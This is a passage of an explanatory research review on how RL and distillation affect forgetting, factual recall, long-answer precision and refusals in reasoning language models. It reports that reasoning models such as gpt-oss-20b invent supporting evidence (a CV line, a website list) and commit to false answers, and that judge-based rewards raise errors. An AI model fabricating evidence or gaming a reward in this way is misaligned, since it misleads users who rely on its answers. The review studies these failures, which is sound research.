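$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the models agree and grows as they differ more. After RL, it was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 after SFT. However, the SFT figures are for the model trained on ordinary answers, not the one trained on reasoning text.

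Another measure was the shift in token rank. The trained model generates a response, and the base model ranks every possible next token at each position in it. The shift is zero if the trained model always picks the base model's top-ranked token. The average shift was 0.98 places after RL and 10.6 after SFT on ordinary answers. In one word problem, 15 tokens shifted after RL and 390 after SFT on reasoning text. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". However, the SFT response was much longer, so it had many more tokens that could shift.

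The third measure was how far hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, moved during training. Huan and colleagues reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and calculated how far their centre had moved. On mathematics, the centre moved 19.2 units after SFT on reasoning text and 8.5 after RL. On non-reasoning tasks, the distances were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9), even though the SFT model lost 24.6 points on those tasks and the RL model gained 7.5. SFT on ordinary answers moved the centre 113.7 units but did less harm than SFT on reasoning text.

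The movement of hidden states, at least when measured this way, can't explain the losses in the released models either. The hidden states of two 32-billion-parameter SFT models, LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B, both moved 7.5 units on non-reasoning tasks, but LIMO lost 6.3 points on HaluEval and S1.1 lost 26.7. The hidden states of DAPO-Qwen-32B moved only 1.1 units, and it lost 26.6 points.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It used questions about medical codes to compare the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B with those of models derived from it. Similarity to the base model was 0.966 for the instruct model and 0.808 for the distilled model, where 1 means the hidden states point in the same direction. Although the distilled model had moved further from the base, it answered more of the questions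 correctly than the base did, 37.5% against 22.1%. It was still well below the reasoning model's 48.2%.

### Why RL may cause less forgetting

The leading explanation for the difference is that RL trains the model on text it already tends to produce (called on-policy training), while SFT trains it to imitate another model's text.

In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly in its own style 30% of the time, correctly in a teacher's style 1% of the time, and wrongly 69% of the time. RL rewards both kinds of correct answer. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the other two in proportion, they end up at about 97% and 3%, and the new distribution's divergence from the old one is $\ln(1/0.31)$, or 1.17. If SFT on the teacher's answers makes the model use the teacher's style 100% of the time, its answers are also always correct, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.61.

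Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They also found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting of an older task in a small image-recognition network, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models. The proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network. Changes in weights and hidden states were much worse predictors, which is consistent with the mismatch in Huan and colleagues' results.

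Two of their experiments separate the effect of distance from that of the training algorithm. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model caused as little forgetting as RL itself. In the small network, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. The damage from SFT therefore depends on the training text rather than on the method itself.

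In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen instruct models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, even when the SFT text consisted of the model's own correct answers, collected before training began. This complicates the argument above, which implies that those answers are the nearest possible target and should do little harm. Forgetting fell substantially when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so it seems to matter that the text comes from a recent version of the model. Repeated training on a fixed set may also push a model past the target, towards memorising particular answers.

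Removing the drift penalty from RL made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, so the penalty is probably not what protects the model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a further, theoretical reason why correct examples can still do harm. It analyses a simple classifier and shows that fitting a teacher's stylistic preferences can shift decisions that the classifier previously got right. The classifier is a one-token linear model, much simpler than a language model, but the result is consistent with the damage that reasoning-style text did on MC-TACO.

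The learning rate could also explain why SFT causes larger losses than RL. Huan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Rajani and colleagues all used a rate about 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Rajani and colleagues call this an important confound, and say that RL became unstable when they raised its rate. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting from SFT, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and found that RL's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting were still better than SFT's. The higher rate probably accounts for some, but not all, of the losses from SFT.

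Shi and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside the models using a "sparse crosscoder", a tool that describes the activity of several models with one shared set of features. SFT created many features that the base model lacked and suppressed some of the base model's own, while RL mostly kept the shared ones. They then picked out a few features (50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B) that were more active after RL on questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected its answers to between 12.5% and 55.6% of those questions, depending on the model and test.

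They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model had answered all of these questions wrongly and its score could not fall. On a four-option question, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer would be right a third of the time, and several of the gains are close to that. Amplifying randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain comes from disturbing the model in any way.

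### Open-ended recall of facts

None of the mathematics experiments above measured whether a model can still produce a fact unprompted. Two other groups measured this, but they trained their models on factual questions.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) started from three instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning. They removed test questions about facts in the training set, and a language model judged the answers, so unusual wording was unlikely to lower scores much. The table gives the average over the three models. Rejection fine-tuning means repeatedly sampling answers from the current model and applying SFT to the correct ones.

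| Test (accuracy in %) | Before | SFT | Rejection fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

RL raised accuracy most on three of the tests but had no effect on SimpleQA, where small models rarely produce the right answer for RL to reward. RL mostly recovered facts the model could already produce. It fixed about 52% of the model's failures when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. SFT didn't reduce recall on average.

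Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on questions it couldn't answer about rare facts, then tested it on other questions it had also failed, about facts that had probably appeared often in its pretraining data. It answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after RL and 0.96% after SFT. Because the model had failed every test question before training, the experiment couldn't detect facts lost in training.

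They also varied how often they renewed the training text. SFT on one batch of the model's own correct answers recovered 2.40%, while renewing the batch throughout training recovered 9.62%, about as much as RL. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding about forgetting but conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which RL clearly beat rejection fine-tuning. It is therefore still unclear how much a model gains from also learning which of its answers were wrong.

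These results make it plausible that RL can improve factual recall, and they fit the rise in SimpleQA accuracy that DeepSeek measured after each round of RL. They don't show that RL on mathematics has the same effect on small models. Researchers could test that directly by running SimpleQA and TriviaQA on the models Huan and colleagues trained, counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

### The conflict with released models

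RL-only training did better than distillation in the controlled experiments, but Yao and colleagues found the largest losses among released RL-only models. The two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B are the hardest to reconcile with the experiments, because DAPO-Qwen-32B scored lower than the distilled version on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. In Huan and colleagues' survey, DAPO-Qwen-32B also fell from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval and from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval, even though it had drifted little from the base model.

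The results may differ partly because the two sides tested different versions of each method. Huan and colleagues ran RL for only 140 steps. A longer run on narrow problems could do harm that a short one doesn't, though R1-Zero did well on SimpleQA after a far longer run. The distilled models in the controlled experiments learned from mathematics alone, whereas DeepSeek's examples also covered other material. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this mixture is why DeepSeek's distilled models lost less general ability than their own SFT model did. If so, distillation harmed the released models less than the experiments with SFT on mathematics alone would suggest.

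## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

A reasoning model usually differs from its counterpart in two ways: training has changed its weights, and it writes a chain of thought before it answers. Some newer models can answer with or without the chain of thought, so researchers can keep the weights fixed and measure the effect of the chain of thought alone. It often helps a model recall facts, but it also changes how many questions the model attempts, which can affect the number of false answers much more than better recall does.

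### Models with two modes

Alibaba first trained its larger Qwen3 models to reason, using a cold start and reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones. With reasoning switched off, the space for the chain of thought stays empty and the model answers directly.

Switching reasoning off doesn't restore the model from before reasoning training, because the weights stay the same. It also doesn't fully stop the reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 500 mathematics problems with reasoning off, and its answers used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers never did.

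They also fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-7B base model on ordinary answers alone and, separately, on a mixture of ordinary answers and reasoning. The model trained on ordinary answers solved 53.1% of the problems and wrote 430 tokens per answer. The model trained on the mixture, with reasoning off, solved 77.4% and wrote 2,971 tokens per answer. On mathematics, a two-mode model with reasoning off can therefore do much better than a model that never learned to reason. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode as a softened form of thinking, and *Thinking Leakage* (2026) examines how far later training improves that mode simply by bringing the reasoning back. Hidden reasoning may be less of a problem on factual questions, because a trivia answer of a few words leaves less room for it.

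### Accuracy and refusals in the two modes

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning off and on. They used 800 SimpleQA questions and the 824 multi-fact questions in FRAMES, this time without the Wikipedia articles. The prompt told the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Unlike most of the groups discussed so far, they reported both correct and wrong answers, so the share not attempted can be found by subtraction. Each cell gives the result with reasoning off, then on.

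| Model | Test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 |

Turning reasoning on changed accuracy on SimpleQA by only four or five questions, which is well within chance variation. But the share of questions the 8B model answered wrongly fell by 47.1 percentage points, mostly because it attempted 33.3% of the questions instead of 80.9%. If its attempts had been wrong as often as before, wrong answers would still have fallen to 31.7% of all questions. Fewer attempts therefore account for about 45 points of the fall, and more accurate attempts for fewer than 2.

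The 14B model's answers on FRAMES improved with reasoning on. It attempted more questions, which alone would have raised false answers by about 5.5 points, but its attempts were correct so much more often that false answers fell by 2.9 points overall.

Reasoning doesn't always make a model more cautious. Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer over 58% of SimpleQA questions with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its share of correct answers rose by 9.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 19.0.

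Reasoning improves recall more on easier questions, such as those in TriviaQA. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) made three open reasoning models answer with an empty chain of thought. Letting them reason raised the TriviaQA score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 45.2% to 60.1% and that of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gained only 0.9 points. These gains may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a model trained always to reason may answer unusually badly without it. Qwen3-32B, which has a built-in setting for turning reasoning off, gained only 4.0 points on TriviaQA in Yao and colleagues' tests.

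### Thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, six of them open. They added 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up. Gpt-oss-20b has a setting for low, medium or high effort. The other five open models, from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, have no such setting, so whenever one was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times.

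None of the six models became steadily more accurate as its reasoning grew longer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of false answers rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's share fell by over 12 points as its reasoning grew from about 530 to 1,580 tokens. The share fluctuated for the other four models.

Both large changes came mostly from a change in how often the models declined to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers at high effort, 95.0% were to questions it had declined at low effort. Of the distilled model's false answers that disappeared, 88.8% became refusals and 11.2% became correct answers. The 95.0% figure is partly expected, because a new false answer can replace only a refusal or a correct answer, and gpt-oss-20b gives very few correct answers on SimpleQA (3.5% in Ma and Hewitt's test). With so few correct answers to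 lose, a 25-point rise in false answers can hardly have come from anywhere except refusals.

It isn't clear why the two models moved in opposite directions. The word "Wait" suggests that the answer so far is wrong, so it may have pushed the distilled model towards declining to answer. Taking a majority vote over 15 separate answers also reduced false answers in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way, again mainly by increasing refusals.

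In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to a false answer. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low reasoning effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested several years, including 2005, then made up evidence for 2005: a line on his CV, a list on the society's website, and a sentence it recalled reading. It had no access to any of these. It treated each made-up detail as a reason to trust the next, and answered 2005 when the correct year is 1993.

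Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the false answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, which they interpret as earlier commitment. But the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the false answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The model then wrote far more text in which it could justify that answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites separate evidence that models' reflection mostly confirms their first answer and rarely changes it.

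### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

A model can fail a factual question because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage. They then asked about the fact in different wordings and in both directions, since a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

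In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not retrieve directly, and at most about 20% of those they didn't appear to have stored. The open models in the study, Google's Gemma 3 family, are not reasoning models, but their results show that larger models store more facts. The 1-billion-parameter version failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Missing facts may explain why reasoning did not improve the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA.

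Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning clearly helped the larger Qwen3-32B. They sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in a given number of tries. With many tries, reasoning nearly doubled that share. This measures whether the model can produce a correct answer, not how reliably it does so, and users normally get only one answer. About 90% of the questions need only a single step, and the gains were no larger on the multi-step questions, so breaking a problem into parts doesn't seem to be the main benefit.

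Researchers have proposed three ways in which reasoning could help with such simple questions.

**Extra computation.** A model runs its network once for every token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation, whatever the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from being in reasoning mode. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

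The content of the reasoning must matter too, because filler never matched real reasoning when the model had many tries. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the tenth king from the list, gave the model the other nine, and switched reasoning off. It still answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of the same length, it named the wrong king. Across the whole test, short lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, even after the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer.

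Zhang and colleagues tested R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the meaning of medical codes. To identify code 57.95, a reasoning model may first recall the chapter that contains it, then the group from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure itself, which is replacing a urinary catheter. V3 tended to guess directly, and it scored 54.1% to R1's 77.8%. When the prompt told V3 to go through the hierarchy before answering, its score rose to 71.7%, while R1's barely changed, to 79.2%. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, a similar prompt raised V3 from 43.0% to 56.9% and R1 from 51.3% to 56.9%.

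V3's weights stayed the same throughout, so most of its disadvantage on these tests came from what it wrote before answering, not from missing facts. This also helps to explain why DeepSeek's early checkpoints could write long chains of thought without recalling more than V3, since the text aids recall only if it leads towards the fact. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and found that in 80% of them the model wrote words such as "wait" but never changed its first guess.

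R1's method doesn't help on every question. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models for the nearest category shared by two patent codes and scored how well each model recalled the path to it. V3 scored higher than R1 when the path was short (0.865 against R1's 0.725, out of 1), but R1 did better when it was longer. Each length had only 20 questions, so the exact length at which R1 overtakes V3 is uncertain.

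None of these mechanisms can supply a fact that the model lacks. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Without outside sources, a model's final answer can't contain more information about the truth than its weights do, however long it reasons. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the weights hold information $I$ about the right one, the chance of not answering correctly is at least

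$$1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For a stranger's birthday, with $m = 365$ and $I = 0$, this lower bound on the error rate is about 88%. The bound is loose, since pure guessing would fail 99.7% of the time, but it implies that once a model has retrieved what it can, attempting further questions adds almost only false answers.

### When a recalled fact is false

A chain of facts can lead to a wrong answer as well as a right one. One FRAMES question asks for the central antagonist of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. The table compares the correct steps with the steps gpt-oss-20b took at high reasoning effort in Zhao and colleagues' test.

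| Step | Correct | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gearbox | Gearbox |
| Release year | 2022 | 2024 |
| Ten years earlier | 2012 | 2014 |
| Gearbox game from that year | *Borderlands 2* | *Borderlands: The Pre-Sequel* |
| Central antagonist | Handsome Jack | "The Ark" |

The model subtracted correctly, and the game it chose does date from 2014. But the false release year led it to the wrong game, and it also named the wrong antagonist for that game. It briefly considered 2022 and *Borderlands 2* but dismissed them. At low effort, it started from the same false year, couldn't settle on a game, and declined to answer. The extra reasoning didn't cause the first error, but it led the model to fabricate an answer instead of declining.

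Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled in its reasoning, over 100 attempts at each question. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when every recalled fact was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that gap could arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, and a smaller gap remained. Even this gap may be slightly too large, because for some questions they had only ten attempts of one kind, and noise in those scores can produce a similar pattern. Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. That filter needs a search engine, which could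 usually find the answer directly, so it is more promising for rewarding accurate reasoning during training than for answering questions.

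## Factual precision in long answers

Most of the tests so far ask for one short answer. People also ask models for explanations and biographies, which can contain fifty or more factual claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first posted August 2025) compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B on long answers like these. In both pairs, web searches supported a smaller share of the reasoning model's claims, even though R1 scores higher than V3 on SimpleQA.

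### How VeriScore checks an answer

The team scored the answers with VeriScore, a program that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). It works in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time and lists the claims that someone could check. Each claim describes a single event or state, such as the founding of NVIDIA by Jensen Huang in California in 1993. The model replaces pronouns with names and skips advice, opinion and fiction.
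2. **Search.** The program enters each claim into Google and collects the titles and short extracts of up to ten results.
3. **Verification.** A second language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim. If they don't, the claim is "unsupported".

For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$ in total,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{detail} = S.$$

Precision is the long-answer equivalent of the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, so leaving out a fact doesn't lower it. An answer consisting of one true claim has a precision of 100%. The amount of detail in a model's answers shows whether it achieved high precision by saying very little.

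### R1 and QwQ-32B against their counterparts

Chen and colleagues used six sets of prompts. Each cell gives the counterpart's result, then the reasoning model's.

| Prompts | V3 → R1: precision (%) | V3 → R1: detail | Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B: precision (%) | Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B: detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (questions written by GPT-4) | 75.0 → 65.3 | 43.1 → 42.1 | 73.6 → 56.7 | 33.8 → 42.8 |
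| FAVA (requests for information) | 63.0 → 50.8 | 36.6 → 32.2 | 57.8 → 44.3 | 25.2 → 34.0 |
| AlpacaFact (real users' requests) | 66.9 → 55.5 | 35.2 → 30.0 | 65.7 → 53.1 | 27.4 → 36.3 |
| Biography (people in Wikipedia) | 39.8 → 31.8 | 24.0 → 19.0 | 26.5 → 15.5 | 10.1 → 10.7 |
| Factory-Hard (difficult prompts checked by people) | 22.3 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 8.0 | 22.6 → 13.9 | 8.9 → 8.8 |
| FactBench-Hard (chatbot prompts that often draw false claims) | 62.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 30.5 | 62.2 → 46.1 | 26.1 → 31.5 |
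| **Average** | **55.0 → 44.7** | **30.7 → 27.0** | **51.4 → 38.3** | **21.9 → 27.3** |

Precision fell on every set in both pairs, by 7.5 to 12.8 points for R1 and by 8.7 to 16.9 points for QwQ-32B. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance. In *FactReasoner* (2025), which tested VeriScore and other automatic checkers on labelled biographies, the precision of individual answers had a standard deviation of about 20 points. R1's precision fell by 8.0 points on the 183 biography prompts, and the standard error of that gap is about 2 points if answers vary as much here.

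QwQ-32B's answers contained more supported claims than its counterpart's, but also many more doubtful ones. R1's answers were less precise and less detailed than V3's on all six sets.

Dividing average detail by average precision estimates the total number of claims per answer, and subtracting the supported claims leaves the unsupported ones. The estimate is rough because average precision gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. The team published measured counts of unsupported claims for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for five models that it trained from that model, and the estimates are 25% to 30% too high for all six. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the estimate is 28.7 unsupported claims, but the measured average is 22.1. The last column below assumes a similar error for the other models.

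| Model | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported, by division | Unsupported, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7 | 25 | 19–20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 33 | 26–27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.9 | 21 | 16–17 |
| QwQ-32B | 27.3 | 44 | 34–35 |

By this estimate, an average R1 answer has six or seven more unsupported claims than a V3 answer and nearly four fewer supported ones. QwQ-32B adds about 5 supported claims and 18 unsupported ones, so less than a quarter of its extra claims are supported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer answers are less precise mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows and begins to speculate. This explanation fits QwQ-32B well, but it can't explain much of R1's loss of precision, since R1 made only slightly more claims than V3.

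GPT-4o, used as a judge, more often chose the less factually precise answers. When asked which of two answers better followed the user's instructions, it chose R1's over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ-32B's over Qwen2.5-32B's 68% of the time. On Factory-Hard, it chose QwQ-32B's answers 75.7% of the time, although only 13.9% of their claims had support. A reader who doesn't check the claims might choose the same way. Training on such preferences can make answers less accurate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training Qwen3-8B with a general judge as the reward raised its share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

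### Unsupported claims and false claims

An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims. They contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims (2.8% of all claims) and left the rest undecided. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people came across stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which may be true, but no search result mentioned both the tigers and the period.

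The 26 or so unsupported claims in an R1 answer are therefore not all fabrications. Part of the gap between R1 and V3 could also come from R1 making claims that are harder to look up. A model trained to reason might draw more connections between facts, and a search extract is much more likely to confirm that two events happened than that one caused the other.

The biography results suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gap. Biographies consist mostly of simple statements about people, dates and works, which are the easiest to check against search results. Yet R1 lost a fifth of its precision on them, and QwQ-32B lost two fifths.

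VeriScore is also unreliable on individual answers. On the labelled biographies in *FactReasoner*, its precision scores were off by 13 or 14 points on average, which is more than the average gap between R1 and V3. These errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, unless VeriScore is stricter with the reasoning model's writing style, which would create a false gap between the models.

Checking a sample of answers by hand would settle the matter, but Chen and colleagues did not do this, and they list it as a limitation of the study. They cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer, so checking 100 answers from each of the four models would cost $1,600. It could cost more, because these answers may be longer than the ones the estimate was based on.

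### Why short and long answers can give opposite results

A SimpleQA question determines which fact the model must recall, whereas in a long answer the model also selects which facts to include. When the Meta team asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what the Bellevue Hospital Center is, the model made up the founder's name, the founding date and the number of emergency visits a year, none of which a good answer required.

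A model can therefore recall more facts than another and still write less reliable answers. Suppose there are 30 checkable facts about a scientist. When asked about them one at a time, the first model gets 20 right and the second gets 22. When asked for a biography, the first model writes 18 of the facts and 6 false claims, for a precision of 75%. The second writes 16 of the facts and 12 false claims, for a precision of 57%. The second model has the same pattern as R1, with better recall on short questions but lower precision and less detail in long answers.

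One possible cause is that reasoning models guess more often. Guessing can raise accuracy on SimpleQA, but it would lower precision in a long answer because every wrong guess counts. More guessing should also add a few supported claims, as it did for QwQ-32B. R1's answers had fewer supported claims than V3's, so R1 must also have left out or failed to recall facts that V3 included.

Long answers can be less accurate even when the model doesn't choose which claims to make. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five questions on each of 600 topics and put them to 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, first one at a time and then all five in a single request. All but the two smallest models were less accurate when they answered the five together. Accuracy also fell for the Qwen3 models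 with reasoning switched on. A typical model was right in one format and wrong in the other for 22% to 27% of the facts.

In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth. The authors attribute this to the burden of handling several requests at once. But a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may have started with the most obvious facts and moved on to obscure ones. Asking the fifth questions alone would show how much of the fall comes from their difficulty.

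They also found that a model was right 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, and 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as errors leading to more errors. However, half of the topics were popular and half obscure, so a run of correct answers may just mean the topic was easy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found only weak signs that one error leads to the next.

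Reasoning seems to help with long answers when the model doesn't have to supply the facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked them to write a text that stuck to it. Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did better with reasoning on in nearly every task. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because the settings used with reasoning off penalized repeated words, and the task requires the model to repeat the claims it was given. Still, the results suggest that QwQ-32B's low precision comes from what it recalls and includes, not from a general inability to write a long, accurate text.

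Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is RL aimed at mathematics and code, which doesn't take factual accuracy into account. Their comparison can't test this because V3 also had RL and was trained partly on R1's output. It does show that models trained with both SFT and RL can still make factual errors in long answers, although such models were the ones that improved on short questions in Yao and colleagues' study. R1 had both kinds of training, and QwQ-32B probably did.

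### A distilled model on similar tests

Two pairs of models are a small sample. The closest thing to a replication is in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu. They were testing their own training method, but they also published scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as well as for its base model and the instruct model of the same size. They gave the base model ten solved examples first.

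| Precision (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (base) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 46.8 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| LongWiki (questions based on Wikipedia) | 43.5 | 54.8 | 53.2 |
| LongFact | 68.5 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Factory-Hard | 30.2 | 38.8 | 28.6 |

The distilled model was less precise than the instruct model on all four sets, which agrees with the Meta results. The gaps were large on FActScore (12.4 points) and Factory-Hard (10.2 points). The other two gaps were small enough to be due to chance, because each set had only 250 prompts.

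The distilled model was clearly more precise than its base model on LongWiki and LongFact and about equal on the other two sets. It also wrote less. On LongFact, the recall scores imply at least 39 supported claims per answer for the base model and 26 for the distilled one. Li and colleagues say the distilled models often fall short of their base models on long answers, which is true of how many facts they state but not of how reliable those facts are.

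The choice of counterpart matters here too, but in the opposite direction from SimpleQA. The caution that lowers an instruct model's accuracy on short questions can raise its precision in long answers. Comparing a reasoning model with an instruct model will therefore tend to make the reasoning model look better on short-question accuracy and worse on long-answer precision. V3 is an instruct model, so this could explain part of R1's mixed record. Chen and colleagues don't specify which version of Qwen2.5-32B they used, but it was probably also the instruct version.

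Precision scores aren't directly comparable across studies, because the checkers differ. Li and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and searched a copy of Wikipedia, while the Meta team used VeriScore's small fine-tuned models and Google. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. A stricter checker would lower every model's score, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

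Newer models still make factual errors in long answers. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated information in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The amount of reasoning also significantly affected the fabrication rate.

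## Declining to answer

A model can avoid giving a false answer by declining to answer. Differences in how often models declined could explain several of the conflicting results on short factual questions, but most of those studies didn't report refusal counts. Other studies that tested refusals directly found that reasoning training usually makes models answer more of the questions they should decline. But most of the questions in those tests have no answer, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise when it doesn't know a fact.

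### When guessing pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. That is more than 0 only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0, and guessing raises the expected score however unlikely the model is to be right. The threshold is 1/2 for $c = 1$ and 3/4 for $c = 3$. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer when $c = 1$, where its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and decline when $c = 3$, where its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

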